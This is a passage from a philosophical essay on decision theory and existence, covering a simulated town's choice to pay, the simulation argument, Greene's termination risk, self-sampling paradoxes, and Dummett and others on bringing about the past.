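*You're in Newcomb's Box* explicitly distinguishes people who would not want to stop existing from people who would mind never having existed. Its author says he considers the universe better with him in it. Even so, he thinks an agent should weigh a reduced chance of having existed against everything else she cares about, unless she considers never having existed infinitely bad.

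The town shows how much depends on the exact value. Let v be the value of a town that never runs. With an operator who is right 99% of the time, the two policies are worth:

- Pay: 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × v = 69.3 + 0.01v
- Keep: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × v = 1 + 0.99v

Pay is better when 69.3 + 0.01v > 1 + 0.99v. This simplifies to 68.3 > 0.98v, so v must be below about 69.7.

| Value of never running | Pay | Keep | Better policy |
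|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 68.8 | −48.5 | Pay |
| 0 | 69.3 | 1 | Pay |
| 50 | 69.8 | 50.5 | Pay |
| 70 | 70.0 | 70.3 | Keep |
| 100 | 70.3 | 100 | Keep |

Life in a town that pays is worth 70, and choosing Pay is better than choosing Keep only if the value of never existing is below a limit just under 70. In 98 cases out of 100, choosing Pay instead of Keep means that a paying town runs where none would have, and in one case it lowers the value of life by 30 in a town that would have run anyway. The limit is exactly 70 with a perfect forecaster and 60 with one who is right only 80% of the time. In Procreation, with Heighn's figures, the corresponding limit is about $90,800.

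Someone who thinks that a paying town is well worth having will easily meet these limits, and the original choice of 0 did not need to be exact. But a value still had to be chosen, because neither FDT nor the forecast determines it.

### Adding a constant

Utility scales normally have no natural zero. If an agent adds 50 to the value of every outcome, the expected value of every option rises by 50 and the order of the options stays the same. Fallenstein noticed that the order can change under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, by which a chooser gives zero to every world where she does not exist.

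Suppose the townspeople subtract 80 from the value of life in the town, so that a town that pays gets −10 and one that keeps gets 20. Keeping is still better by 30, and a person choosing inside a running town needs to know only that difference. But if the value of an unrun town stays fixed at 0, Pay is worth 0.99 × (−10) = −9.9 and Keep is worth 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The subtraction therefore makes paying the worse policy, although it was better by a wide margin before.

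Fallenstein's own example is an agent whom Omega creates only if it predicts that she will press a certain button. Under the rule, the agent presses if the world she would live in has a value above zero, but adding a constant to the values can move any world above or below zero. Fallenstein found nothing in her idea of updating that could determine where zero should be, but she did find something like a value for not existing in her ideas about what is good.

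The objection is serious for anybody who offers the rule as a careful way of updating on one's existence. It is less serious for an FDT town, which can list never running as an outcome with its own value and subtract 80 from that as well. An unrun town then gets −80, Pay comes to −10.7 and Keep to −79, and the gap is 68.3, as it was at the start. But the townspeople have to know more than most choosers do. Besides knowing how much worse paying is than keeping, they have to say how much worse it would be if nobody ever ran them, and for whom.

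### Worse for whom

Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. John Broome has argued that it cannot, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz think that existing can be better for a living person, even though it would not have been worse for her if she had never existed.

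If Broome is right, and the townspeople care only about what is good for them, the table has no entry for an unrun town. They might leave that outcome out and average over the rest, which gives 70 for Pay and 100 for Keep. This amounts to setting v at 70 when assessing Pay and at 100 when assessing Keep, so no single value of v gives both averages. They could still have an impersonal reason to Pay, if they thought the world would be better with a flourishing town in it. They would then be giving up 30 for the sake of the world, and could not describe it as something given in exchange for their own lives.

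On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, the townspeople may rank a paying town above no town for their own sakes, because they are alive. Schwarz grants his chooser a similar preference by stipulating that she values even a miserable existence. He still thinks she should not have children, because she cannot now choose whether to exist.

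## Building simulations as evidence about one's own origin

An operator decided whether to run the townspeople. A civilisation with enough computing power could face the same decision about simulated people of its own. It could also be in the townspeople's position without knowing it, since people inside a simulation may be able to build computers too. Some people have therefore wondered whether a civilisation's choice to simulate people like its own members, or to refuse, settles whether those members live in a simulation themselves.

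### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can simulate their own history in detail, almost none of the survivors want to run many of these "ancestor-simulations", or we are almost certainly living in one. He assumes that a computer reproducing the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail would be conscious.

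Among people with experiences like ours, the share who live in simulations is pfN / (pfN + 1), where p is the fraction of civilisations that survive long enough to run such simulations, f is the fraction of survivors that are interested in running them, and N is the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The size of the population cancels out because a simulation contains about as many people as the history it imitates.

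Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take at most about 10³⁵ operations. A planet-sized computer, using designs that engineers already understand, could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could run the whole simulation in a ten-millionth of a second. N could therefore be enormous. If one civilisation in 1,000 survives (p), one survivor in 1,000 is interested in running such simulations (f), and each of those runs a billion (N), then pfN is 1,000 and 99.9% of people like us live in simulations. Bostrom says that someone who cannot tell whether she is simulated should set her probability of living in a simulation equal to that share. To keep that probability low, she has to believe that p or f is very close to zero.

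Bostrom suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among three possibilities, only one of which is that we live in a simulation. He added that if we ever created ancestor-simulations ourselves, we would have strong evidence against the other two and would have to conclude that we live in a simulation. His remark is about what we would learn from building them, but we would also decide whether to build them, so someone who hopes to be living in a simulation, or dreads it, may be tempted to decide accordingly.

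### Simulations with an afterlife

In 2015 a contributor to an online forum proposed that humanity build many simulations in which anyone who dies is moved to a long, though finite, simulated heaven. If humanity set out to do this, people would have more reason to think that they already live in such a simulation and have a heaven ahead of them. The simulated people would be new individuals, not copies of the dead, so the idea relies on our being unable to tell our position from theirs. The contributor expected it to appeal especially to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, since they might feel that they were in some sense securing an afterlife for themselves, and even for friends who had already died.

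Two-boxers were supposed to get some comfort too. Once they know that other people have this motive, they have reason to expect such simulations, and so to suspect that an earlier civilisation built their own world. In the contributor's invented figures, a person's confidence that she lives in a simulation rises to 20% when the machines are ready but still off, 50% when they start, and 95% if nearly all the simulated worlds build simulations of their own.

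The most persistent critic in the comments thought that this confused the future with the present. When many people want something, it is more likely to happen, but no more likely to be the case already. For example, the number of believers in a religion affects the chances of a religious state but has no bearing on whether their god exists. Another participant replied that simulations are different, because whether we live in one depends on what societies like ours tend to do, and our own society is an example. He still thought the evidence was very weak, which seems fair, since humanity is the only civilisation anyone has observed and an afterlife is only one of the many things people want.

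One objection is that if simulated heavens were common, we should expect to be in one by now. If 80 years of ordinary life led to 10,000 years in heaven, more than 99% of simulated experience would take place there. A natural reply is that people in heaven would know where they are, so we should compare ourselves only with people who still seem to be living ordinary lives. It is disputed whether we may restrict the comparison this way, and the cases of Adam and Eve below depend on the answer.

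### A game with a thousand copies

*Simulation argument meets decision theory*, an earlier online post by pallas, reduces the problem to a game with money. A player's computer has two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates 1,000 simulated copies of her. Each copy faces what looks like the same game, but the copies' buttons create no one. Each player cares only about how much money she herself will have at the end. Since the players are identical and see the same things, they all press the same button, and none of them knows whether she is the original.

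| | Original player | Each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "sim" | $10 | $2 |
| Presses "not sim" | $9 | $1 |

Whoever the player is, she gets $1 more for pressing "sim", so causal decision theory (CDT) favours it. If she treats her choice as evidence about who she is, she should press "not sim" instead. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and will get $9. If she presses "sim", she is one of 1,001 people in the same position and should expect (1 × $10 + 1,000 × $2) / 1,001, or about $2.01.

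Commenters noted the similarity to Newcomb's problem, but nobody in this game gains from pressing "not sim". The original gets $9 instead of $10, and the average is higher only because the copies, who would have received $2 each, never exist. One commenter compared pressing "sim" to erasing everyone's best evidence of global warming, which would change what people expect without changing the climate. He thought the player should press "sim" unless she believes a copy would be as much a continuation of her as the original. In that case, pressing "sim" would mean giving up a certain $9 for a probable $2.

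The two ways of counting in the town example also favor different answers here. If we count only the players who exist, "not sim" is worth an average of $9 and "sim" $2.01. If we count all 1,001 possible players, with $0 for a copy who is never created, "sim" still averages $2.01, but "not sim" averages less than a cent. "Not sim" would do better on this second count only if never being created were worth slightly more than the $2 a copy would have received. A commenter who tried to solve the game by choosing the output with the best results, much as functional decision theory (FDT) would, got stuck on the question "best outcome for whom?"

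pallas also asks what happens if the computer runs the copies a year later. A player who is about to press "sim" should give herself 1,000 chances in 1,001 of being a copy, and therefore of living a year later than she seems to. If she is about to press "not sim", she can be sure that it is the earlier year. Can she then "choose" which year it is? One participant favoured a sense of "influence" broad enough to allow this.

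I think that sense is misleading. The original plays in the earlier year whichever button she presses, and pressing "sim" only makes her wrongly confident that it is the later year. Her choice doesn't move anybody from one year to the other, but it does decide whether anyone in the later year will have the same thoughts.

### The case for refusing to build

Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, advises against running ancestor-simulations, the opposite of the afterlife proposal. Any computing done inside a simulation uses the resources of the unsimulated world, which he calls the basement. If simulated people ran simulations whose inhabitants did the same, the demand for those resources would have no limit. Programmers today usually stop a program that behaves like this, and simulators might do the same. They could instead alter the simulated world so that nobody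 in it wanted such computers, but that would make it useless for research into real history. So a civilisation that starts its own ancestor-simulations risks having its world shut down, just when it has the most reason to think it lives in a simulation.

Greene gives the example of Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life, each indistinguishable from the real one to the Margaret inside it. The program ends any simulation in which Margaret decides to run it. She values running the program at 1 if she is in unsimulated reality and −1 if she is in a simulation, and she values not running it at 0.

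Let q be the probability that she is in a simulation, given that she runs the program. Running it is worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1), or 1 − 2q. If all the Margarets decide for the same reasons, q is close to 1 and running it is worth nearly −1, so evidential decision theory (EDT) favours not running it.

Under CDT, she should run the program only if she thinks the chance that doing so would end her life is below one half. But the more confident she is that she will run it, the more reason she has to think that she is in a simulation and that running it would be fatal, so running it looks safer when she expects not to. Some causal decision theorists think that CDT gives no stable advice in such cases. Greene thinks it is plainly irrational for her to run the program.

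He also argues that if Margaret expects to leave the program alone, for reasons that the Margaret in the basement would share, she can infer that no one ever ran it and that she is not in one of its simulations. He thinks we should start from the same reasoning, although we know far less than Margaret does about how simulators behave. Even a small chance of destroying the world is normally enough to rule out an experiment. He considers the hope that simulators would move us to a paradise after shutting down our world, and compares it to speculative theology.

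This advice and the afterlife proposal both treat our decision as a sign of what our creators decided. Greene needs this idea to argue that people who refrain probably live in the basement, but his warning about being shut down doesn't require it. If we live in a simulation that its operators will stop once we start our own, then starting ours would cause the shutdown in the ordinary way, after we had acted. A follower of CDT therefore has reason to refrain if she is confident enough that she lives in such a simulation. If the shutdown would be 1,000 times as bad as the research would be good, a probability of about one in 1,000 is enough.

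Margaret's instability matters less with stakes like these. It matters even less if the simulator might be someone unlike her, because refraining would then no longer convince her that she was in the basement, so she would have a reason to refrain whatever she expected to do. Greene's harder problem is estimating the probability, which he has to base on what programmers do now. The afterlife proposal also relies on a guess, but a different one, since its 95% figure assumes that simulators let simulated worlds build their own simulations.

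### Evidence, shared procedures and causes

People who discuss these proposals often conflate three claims that need very different support: that our choice is evidence about what civilisations like ours do, that our creators used the same decision procedure as we do, and that our choice caused us to be simulated.

Our choice is evidence about whether we are simulated as long as we resemble other civilisations and are unsure beforehand how they behave. A two-boxer can accept this, as she can accept any other statistical inference. Suppose it is equally likely that almost no civilisations build simulations and that half of them do, each running billions. We then have about an even chance of living in a simulation. If we build simulations, it becomes very unlikely that almost nobody does, and the probability that we are simulated rises to nearly 100%. Refusing is much weaker evidence and lowers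 the probability only to about 33%, because half of all civilisations might still be building. A civilisation that builds only to get good news about itself also learns less, since it has observed only what civilisations with that motive do.

For our creators to have used our decision procedure, they would have had to face the same choice with the same information, including the same doubt about their own origin, and work out the answer as we do. Greene stipulates this for Margaret, whose simulations contain other Margarets. Bostrom's simulators, by contrast, are far more advanced than we are, and he takes seriously the possibility that they regard many human desires as silly. If our creators did share our procedure, then under FDT we would evaluate the option of building simulations by supposing that they built them too.

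Even then, the afterlife proposal runs into the difficulty about existence. If the shared procedure yields "refuse", the people in the simulations never exist, rather than living ordinary lives in the basement. A civilisation in the basement that builds the simulations pays for the machines and gets no afterlife. So whether building is better for us depends on how we value never existing, as it did for the town. The proposal would be stronger if our creators were going to run simulations anyway and used our procedure only to decide whether to add an afterlife. The same people would then exist either way, and a procedure that yields "add it" would be better for them.

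Our choice could have made us simulated only by changing how our world began, and the simulation argument provides no way for that to happen. One participant in the 2015 discussion showed how odd the idea is with an example. Suppose that he expects to lose his job tomorrow unless a one-in-1,000 chance event saves him. He resolves to run millions of simulations of himself as he is today, in all of which the event occurs, and concludes that he is almost certainly in one and will keep his job. Most people having his thoughts may keep their jobs. But if he is the unsimulated original, he has committed himself to paying for millions of simulations, and his chance of keeping his job is still one in 1,000.

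### Adam, Eve and the deer

A decision to create people can also seem to affect events that nobody decides. Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* examines this apparent effect under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the principle that a person should reason as if she were a random member of some group of observers, called her reference class. In the cases below, the class contains every intelligent observer who has lived or will live.

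Adam and Eve are the first two people. They know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. On ordinary medical grounds, Eve has an even chance of becoming pregnant if they sleep together. A serpent tells them not to worry. If there is no child, everyone who ever lives is among the first two people. If there is one, and two billion people live in all, only one person in a billion is. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a child, given that they find themselves to be the first two, is

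(½ × 10⁻⁹) / (½ × 10⁻⁹ + ½ × 1), or about one in a billion.

In another version, Adam is tired of hunting, and a wounded deer has a one-in-10,000 chance of limping past the cave that morning. The couple have a sure way of producing a child and firmly intend to have one unless the deer appears. If having a child would again lead to two billion people, Adam should be about 99.999% confident that the deer will appear.

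Eve then tries the method on a pack of cards that Adam has already shuffled. They resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top, and by the same calculation the chance that any other card is on top falls to about one in 20 million. She seems to be choosing the result of a shuffle after it has happened.

Bostrom also gives a version that people might be able to carry out. In 2100 an all-powerful world government, UN++, learns of a series of possible gamma-ray bursts that would damage human settlements, each with a 90% chance of happening. It resolves that, for each burst that happens, it will multiply the number of humans who will ever live by a factor m. With a single burst and m at 1,000, the probability of the burst falls from 90% to (0.9 / 1,000) / (0.9 / 1,000 + 0.1), which is under 1%.

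### How the Self-Indication Assumption cancels the result

A rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), gives extra weight to worlds that contain more people. In one common formulation, a person treats her own existence as more likely if her reference class has more members, and then also applies the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA).

| | No child | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | ½ | ½ |
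| Share of people who are among the first two | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| Weight under SSA (the two rows above multiplied) | ½ | 1 in 2 billion |
| Number of people who ever live | 2 | 2 billion |
| Weight under SIA (SSA weight × number of people) | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, Eve's chance of pregnancy is even again, so the serpent's argument fails. Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, calls this procedure "inflate-and-claw-back". It raises the probability of a world with more people, then cancels the increase because so few of them are in Eve's position. He prefers to skip both steps and count only the people who have the same evidence as oneself. There are two such people whether or not Eve has a child, so her odds of pregnancy stay at the medical estimate. This method also removes the need to choose a reference class.

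SIA also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the physical evidence is evenly balanced between two theories of the universe, one with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion, and we can't tell which of those observers we are. Someone who accepts SIA should favour the larger universe by a trillion to one before anyone runs an experiment. Carlsmith grants that this is a very bad result, but thinks confidence in the deer is worse.

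### Bostrom's denial of backward causation

Bostrom accepts that, under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Adam should expect the deer to appear. He denies that this gives Adam any power over the deer, or Eve any power over cards already shuffled. Adam could be rational and still be wrong. An onlooker outside the reference class would put the chance of the deer appearing at one in 10,000, whatever Adam intended.

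To work out what would have happened if Adam had formed the intention, Bostrom uses Lewis's idea of the closest possible world, here the one most like ours in its laws and in its history up to that moment. In that world, the deer are where they were and no unknown force drives them towards caves, so almost certainly no deer appears. We can see that Adam's method would fail because we know that billions of people came after him. Adam doesn't know this, so he cannot correct himself by adopting our view.

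Adam's choice still gives him information about the deer, which is puzzling. Bostrom compares the choice to a falling barometer, which indicates rain without causing it. He also distinguishes the probability of a deer given that Adam forms the intention from the claim that a deer would have come if he had formed it. The probability is high only because Adam takes into account a fact about himself, that he is one of the first two people. Bostrom thinks causes should be objective and not depend on who is asking.

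This is a convincing reason to deny that Adam causes anything, but it does not settle what he or UN++ should do. Bostrom says that non-causal decision theories would recommend the gamma-ray plan if a burst were bad enough. That is true of EDT for an agent who accepts SSA, but not of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed years later. Neither a gamma-ray burst nor a deer computes anyone's decision procedure, so FDT treats both, like the termites, as independent of the agent's choice.

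Under CDT, UN++ should reject the plan unless it thinks that a long enough run of lucky coincidences would amount to causation. If it does think so, it has reason to make whichever choice it expects to make. For Margaret, by contrast, expecting to run her program was a reason not to run it.

### Carlsmith's criticism

Carlsmith finds SSA's advice unacceptable even without backward causation. In his version, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and a woman in a red jacket has a button that would create a trillion people in blue jackets. She commits to pressing it unless the boulder swerves. Under SSA, she should now expect the puppy to live. Carlsmith calls this "evidential telekinesis" and thinks it would not work. If she also followed EDT, she would pay for access to the button. A follower of CDT would not, because her intentions do not affect whether the boulder swerves.

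Bostrom calls SSA's implications in such cases deeply counterintuitive, and he avoids them by letting the reference class change with what a person knows. Suppose one person in a red jacket is created if a fair coin lands heads, and that person plus a million people in blue jackets if it lands tails. Someone who wakes in the dark assigns heads a probability of 50%. When the lights come on and she sees a red jacket, SSA with a fixed reference class implies that she should be nearly certain of heads. If she instead compares herself only with people who know their jackets are red, her probability stays at 50%.

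Carlsmith objects that she has just ruled out a million ways for tails to be true and none for heads, so by the usual rules of probability her confidence in heads should rise. He also suspects that anyone free to redraw the reference class like this could reach any answer they wanted. I think he is right about both. Bostrom presents the change as a way for people who dislike SSA's consequences to avoid them, and he says he has no further argument against anyone willing to accept them.

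SIA has a telekinesis problem too. Carlsmith imagines a machine that will make a trillion copies of a person, each in a sealed white room, if and only if the boulder swerves. The person then enters a white room herself. Before she goes in, under SIA she has no reason to expect a swerve. Once inside, she has the same evidence as a trillion possible copies, so she should be almost certain that the boulder swerved. She is wrong if it rolled straight on, in which case she is the only person in a white room.

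The plans to build simulations are more like the white room than Adam's cave. SIA could cancel Adam's result because his descendants would know that they were not among the first two people. The people in the planned simulations could not tell their position from ours, so SIA does not cancel the conclusion that we are probably in a simulation if our creators decide as we do and we decide to build. The civilisation in the basement would reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, but it would be mistaken, and its members would get no afterlife however many simulations they built.

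## Whether the past is changed or only depended on

A civilisation that built simulations to secure an afterlife for itself would be acting in the hope that something had already happened. The people of the simulated town seem to act on the same hope when they follow functional decision theory (FDT). In year ten they give up 30 of the 100 that their lives are worth, as though their vote could still settle whether the operator started the machine before year one. A loose description of this could mean either of two things. One is that if they vote to Keep, the town will have existed for ten years and then never have existed. The other is that if they had been going to vote to Keep, the operator would have foreseen it and not run them.

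If the town's choice changed the past, so that the town had existed and then never had, the operator would have both started the machine and not started it. That is a contradiction, and defenders of FDT do not believe it happens. The claim that the past only depends on the choice is not contradictory. On this view, the operator either started the machine or left it off, and which she did depends on what the town chooses. This claim may be false, or it may be true and still give the town no reason to Pay.

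### Why nobody changes the future either

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which set out a forerunner of FDT, ends with a chapter on the idea of change. An egg that is whole at seven in the morning and broken at eight has changed. These two facts are consistent because they are about different times. For the past to change, it would have to be true at first, and later false, that the egg was whole at seven. That would require a second kind of time in which the whole of history could change. Yudkowsky sees no reason to believe in this "higher-order time".

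Yudkowsky draws the less familiar conclusion that nobody changes the future either, because it will turn out only one way, just as the past did. When a student says that she changed her future by working harder, she means that she once expected to fail and now expects to pass. Yudkowsky also allows that one part of the world can make another part turn out differently than it would have if left alone, as when a hand knocks an egg off a table. But the hand is part of the world too, and nothing outside the world can change the course of the world as a whole.

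Yudkowsky would drop the word "change" and say that a decision determines an outcome. He tests this on Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the second box is transparent and contains a large number written on a piece of paper. The player wins $1,000,000 if the number is prime, and the predictor chose a prime only if it expected her to take that box alone. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no act of will can change the player's decision either, because she will only ever make one decision.

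This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one-boxers claim to change the past. It is weaker against a two-boxer, who can agree that nobody changes the past and still point out that her act affects only what comes after it. In the ordinary sense of "determine", the town's vote in year ten does not determine what the operator did earlier. Yudkowsky means that the answer to an abstract computation determines both, and that answer, unlike the vote, does not occur at a particular time.

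The philosopher Michael Dummett had already distinguished changing the past from affecting it in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). He imagines a father who hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago, with few survivors, and who prays that his son was among them. Dummett had heard that orthodox Jewish theologians consider such a prayer blasphemous because it asks God to do something logically impossible. He thought they had misunderstood the prayer, since the father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning that happened. A God who foresaw the prayer could have granted it.

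The town case is close to this one, with an operator in place of God. Dummett also mentions a human version, in which someone acts in order that another person should have known beforehand that she would, and been influenced by that knowledge. He does not pursue it, and turns to whether any attempt to affect the past makes sense.

### Making a situation inconsistent

Nate Soares puts the point in terms of contradiction in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. He returns to the homeowner and her letter about termites, this time with a perfect predictor. Her decision does not affect the termites, but it determines whether the letter comes only to an infested house or only to one without termites.

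Soares suggests that the homeowner, holding the letter, should reason as if she did not yet know whether her situation is possible. If the house is sound and she refuses, she makes her own situation, in his words, "never-have-existed".

He is describing a situation that the predictor imagines, so this isn't the contradictory claim, although it sounds like it. To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor pictures her in a sound house with the letter in front of her, sees that she would refuse, and doesn't send it, so no real letter vanishes. Soares says that the real world is never contradictory. His motto is "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Likewise, a perfect forecaster who considers a town that would Keep has to picture it running in year ten, and then makes sure that this never happens.

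The idea gives the townspeople less guidance than it gives the homeowner. By refusing, she rules out a situation in which she would be $1,000 poorer for nothing. A town that would Keep rules out its own existence, which is worth avoiding only if existing and paying is better than never existing. An online essay, *clarifying logical counterfactuals*, objects more generally that the title of Soares's exchange is only trivially true. Once someone has set aside enough information to have several outcomes to compare, she can describe her choice either as picking the best one or as ruling out the others. That seems right, but neither description settles whether the townspeople should set aside the fact that they are running.

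### Houdini and the coin

If the past depends on a later choice, it seems that someone could wait to see what happened and then choose the other way. Philosophers call this bilking. *Max Black and Backwards Causation* (Garrett 2022) traces the word to Antony Flew. Max Black gave the best-known version in 1956. In his example, Houdini calls heads or tails one minute before somebody tosses a coin, and he is always right. Suppose that his call doesn't influence the toss, that nothing earlier causes both, and that nothing earlier causes the call. One might then say that the toss causes the call.

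Black replied that after Houdini has spoken, we can decline to toss the coin. Houdini's call then has no toss to cause it, although it is exactly like the calls that tosses supposedly caused. Black thought this would be hard, if not impossible, to reconcile with the way we talk about causes. In another argument, which he considered better, we learn to make the coin land as we please, wait for Houdini to say "heads", and try to produce tails. If we succeed, Houdini is not always right. If we can't, his call must be influencing the toss, and the causation runs forwards.

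Garrett thinks both arguments fail. The same kind of event can have different causes on different occasions, as when a second switch turns on a light because the usual switch is off. So perhaps the toss normally causes Houdini's call, and when somebody prevents the toss, preventing it causes the call instead. Our ability to make Houdini wrong also doesn't show that he ever is wrong, since we might never use it. If we do use it now and then, the toss could still have caused his call on the other occasions.

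Garrett admits that these causal laws would be very strange, since anything that stopped the toss, even a lightning strike, would cause the earlier call. He needs the laws only to be possible. He was still defending his verdict on Black in *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction* (2024). The reply works logically, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that such laws exist, and a person who could make Houdini wrong whenever she liked would have an excellent reason to believe that they don't.

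### A town that votes to Keep

The townspeople can try the same thing. They find themselves running, infer that the operator forecast Pay, and resolve to Keep. When they count the votes, nobody vanishes, the machine keeps running, and the town gets the full 100. Theirs is one of the 50 keeping towns whose choice the operator forecast wrongly.

Neither Houdini's problem nor Garrett's strange laws arise here. Black's example excludes any earlier cause of both the call and the toss, but the town has one in its code, which the operator read and which later produced the vote. If a power cut in year nine had stopped the machine before anyone voted, the operator's forecast would still have caused her to start it.

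A town that keeps and survives does not refute FDT. Bilking is a poor test here, because only towns that the operator has already misjudged get to carry it out. Suppose that the inhabitants of all 10,000 codes would resolve to Keep as soon as they found themselves running. The operator, right 99% of the time, would run 100 of them by mistake. All 100 would keep and survive, so a survey of running towns would find only successes. The other 9,900 codes would be in the filing cabinet because their inhabitants would have made the same resolution.

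A better test would be an intervention from outside. Suppose that a colleague, whom the operator never modelled, breaks into the 4,950 running towns that vote to Pay and changes each recorded vote to Keep. All of them go on running. This shows that the recorded vote has no effect on whether the operator started the machine, but FDT does not imply that it does. The colleague has changed the recorded vote but not the townspeople's decision procedure.

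Yudkowsky imagines the two sides arguing over tests of this sort. A causal decision theorist wants some force unknown to the predictor to press the button for one box, and regards this as the only proper way to picture the alternative. A defender of the timeless theory tells her to try taking one box herself, just once, and see what she gets. Yudkowsky grants that neither test can settle the dispute, because it is about the consequences of decisions that nobody makes. He still counts it in favour of his theory that its followers can check their predictions by trying something different.

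The town case lacks that advantage. A player who tries taking both boxes will probably find the opaque one empty, as the theory predicted, but a town that tries keeping can only discover that it is running and has its 100. The evidence for the theory's prediction consists of the many unrun codes, which are in a drawer no townsperson can open.

### When the forecaster is never wrong

With a perfect forecaster, no running town ever votes to Keep, because the operator runs only the towns forecast to vote to Pay. She does not interfere with their debates, and nothing stops anyone from voting for Keep. Some townspeople argue for it, but the side for Pay persuades enough of the others.

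Yudkowsky describes an alien author who writes a novel and then has living people act it out, while hidden machines keep events on track. If a character refuses his part, the machines alter his thoughts or give the part to someone else, so the ending would be the same whatever the characters decided. In the town, by contrast, the vote comes out as it does because of the debate. The debate follows from the code, but Yudkowsky argues that the people in it still determine the vote. Humans exist within physics, so a human choice can determine an outcome only if physics determines it too.

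A town might still decide to Keep purely to defy the forecast. If the operator ran every town and announced her forecast to it, a perfectly defiant town would prove her wrong whatever she announced, so she could not forecast such towns perfectly. Under her actual rule, she correctly forecasts that a defiant town would Keep if she ran it, and so she does not run it. The perfection of her forecasts is therefore a fact about which towns exist. Townspeople who trust the forecast completely still have to debate the choice, but they cannot regard the result as open.

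The grandfather paradox is a harder case. A time traveller goes back to kill his grandfather before his grandfather has any children. If he succeeds, he is never born and nobody makes the journey, so he must fail. Yet he has a gun and a clear shot, and if people tried this repeatedly, a long run of jammed guns and sudden sneezes would need explaining. No such accidents are needed in the town, because the operator never creates the people who would have succeeded. The killing would also cause the killer never to have been born, whereas nothing the townspeople do in year ten sends any effect back to the operator. Yudkowsky's chapter leaves causal loops aside, and he says he would have to revise it if anyone invented a time machine.

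In *Bilking the bilking argument*, Roache (2009) argues that even if attempts to prevent the cause of an already observed effect always failed, this need not be mysterious. She imagines a world divided by a wall, with causes on one side running in the opposite direction in time to causes on the other. Golfers live on one side, cricketers live on the other, and each group sees the other's balls fly backwards. When a hole opens in the wall, a sceptic from each side climbs through to prove that causation over there is normal, by watching a ball move and then preventing whatever supposedly caused it. They cannot both succeed, and since nothing favours either of them, Roache concludes that neither does. To the people on the other side, each attempt fails for some ordinary reason.

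She accepts that if backward causation is possible, there is some sense in which people are not free to prevent the later cause once the effect has happened. She thinks this might show only that agency is different in such a world. The townspeople don't have to accept even this limit on their freedom, because the operator's forecast came before their vote and the story involves no backward causation.

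### The chief who goes on dancing

Bilking does not remove the dependence, but the townspeople still need a reason to act on it. Dummett's main example is about having such a reason. Every second year, a tribe sends its young men to hunt lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two and spend two coming home, and observers then tell the chief whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over before the last two days.

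A visitor tells the chief that the men have already been brave or cowardly, so his dancing is either unnecessary or useless. Dummett notices that the same argument would have kept people out of air-raid shelters in wartime London. Either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't, so taking cover would be either useless or unnecessary. Nobody should accept this, because taking cover may be what saves you. The chief can likewise answer that the men may have been brave precisely because he was going to keep dancing.

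The visitor then asks him to dance on an occasion when the observers have reported cowardice. If he dances and the men were still cowards, the dance does not ensure bravery. If he cannot move his legs, then the men's bravery makes his dancing possible, and by trying to dance he only finds out how the hunt went. Dummett adds a third possibility, that the chief dances and it later emerges that the observers had lied. If this happened often enough, he could go on believing that his dancing is correlated with earlier bravery and that he can dance whenever he chooses. But he would have to stop believing that he can find out, independently of whether he intends to dance, how the men behaved.

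Dummett concluded that nobody can hold all of these beliefs at once. A person can sensibly try to bring about an earlier event only if they have no way to find out, independently of their own intention, whether it happened. Most people would rather give up the idea of affecting the past, but Dummett knew of no argument that would force them to.

The townspeople fail this condition completely. They all know that the operator ran the town, and intending to Keep doesn't make them any less sure of it. They are in the same position as the chief after the hunters have come home and the observers have praised them, when even he would see no point in dancing.

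This helps to explain why existence cases strain intuition more than Newcomb's original puzzle does. An agent facing an opaque box doesn't know what happened, like the father before the radio announcer reads out the list of survivors, so she can choose one box and hope. With transparent boxes she does know, but she could have kept her eyes shut until she had chosen. A townsperson cannot avoid learning that someone ran her, because she has to exist before she can wonder about it. She can therefore never hope that she was run, as the father hopes for his news, or be disappointed to learn that she wasn't, as the chief can be by his.

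Soares's advice to the homeowner would avoid the condition. If she is unsure whether her situation is possible, she no longer thinks the letter settles anything independently of what she intends. To follow the same advice, the townspeople would have to doubt whether they are real or only part of a forecast. Someone who can feel herself worrying about the vote has good reason to reject that doubt.

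Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues that people can intentionally bring about past events without any such limit on what they know. This has some merit. A woman who always leaves home on time may be sure that she will catch her train, and she doesn't conclude that she can stay in bed. But her confidence depends on her intention to leave, and she would lose it if she decided to sleep in. The townspeople would still be confident that they exist if they decided to Keep. So even if knowing that an event happened doesn't by itself stop people from bringing it about, the townspeople have a kind of knowledge that makes paying look pointless.

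### Whether any policy is left to choose

A defender of FDT can say that Dummett's condition applies to acts, and that the townspeople are choosing a policy and still working out the answer the operator forecast. Soares's correspondent in the MIRI exchange accepts that FDT is best for someone choosing in advance. But he thinks a person who cares about her own life from here on, and not about other instances of herself, should then do whatever is best given what she knows, as causal decision theory (CDT) advises. By that reasoning, the time for the townspeople to choose a policy has passed.

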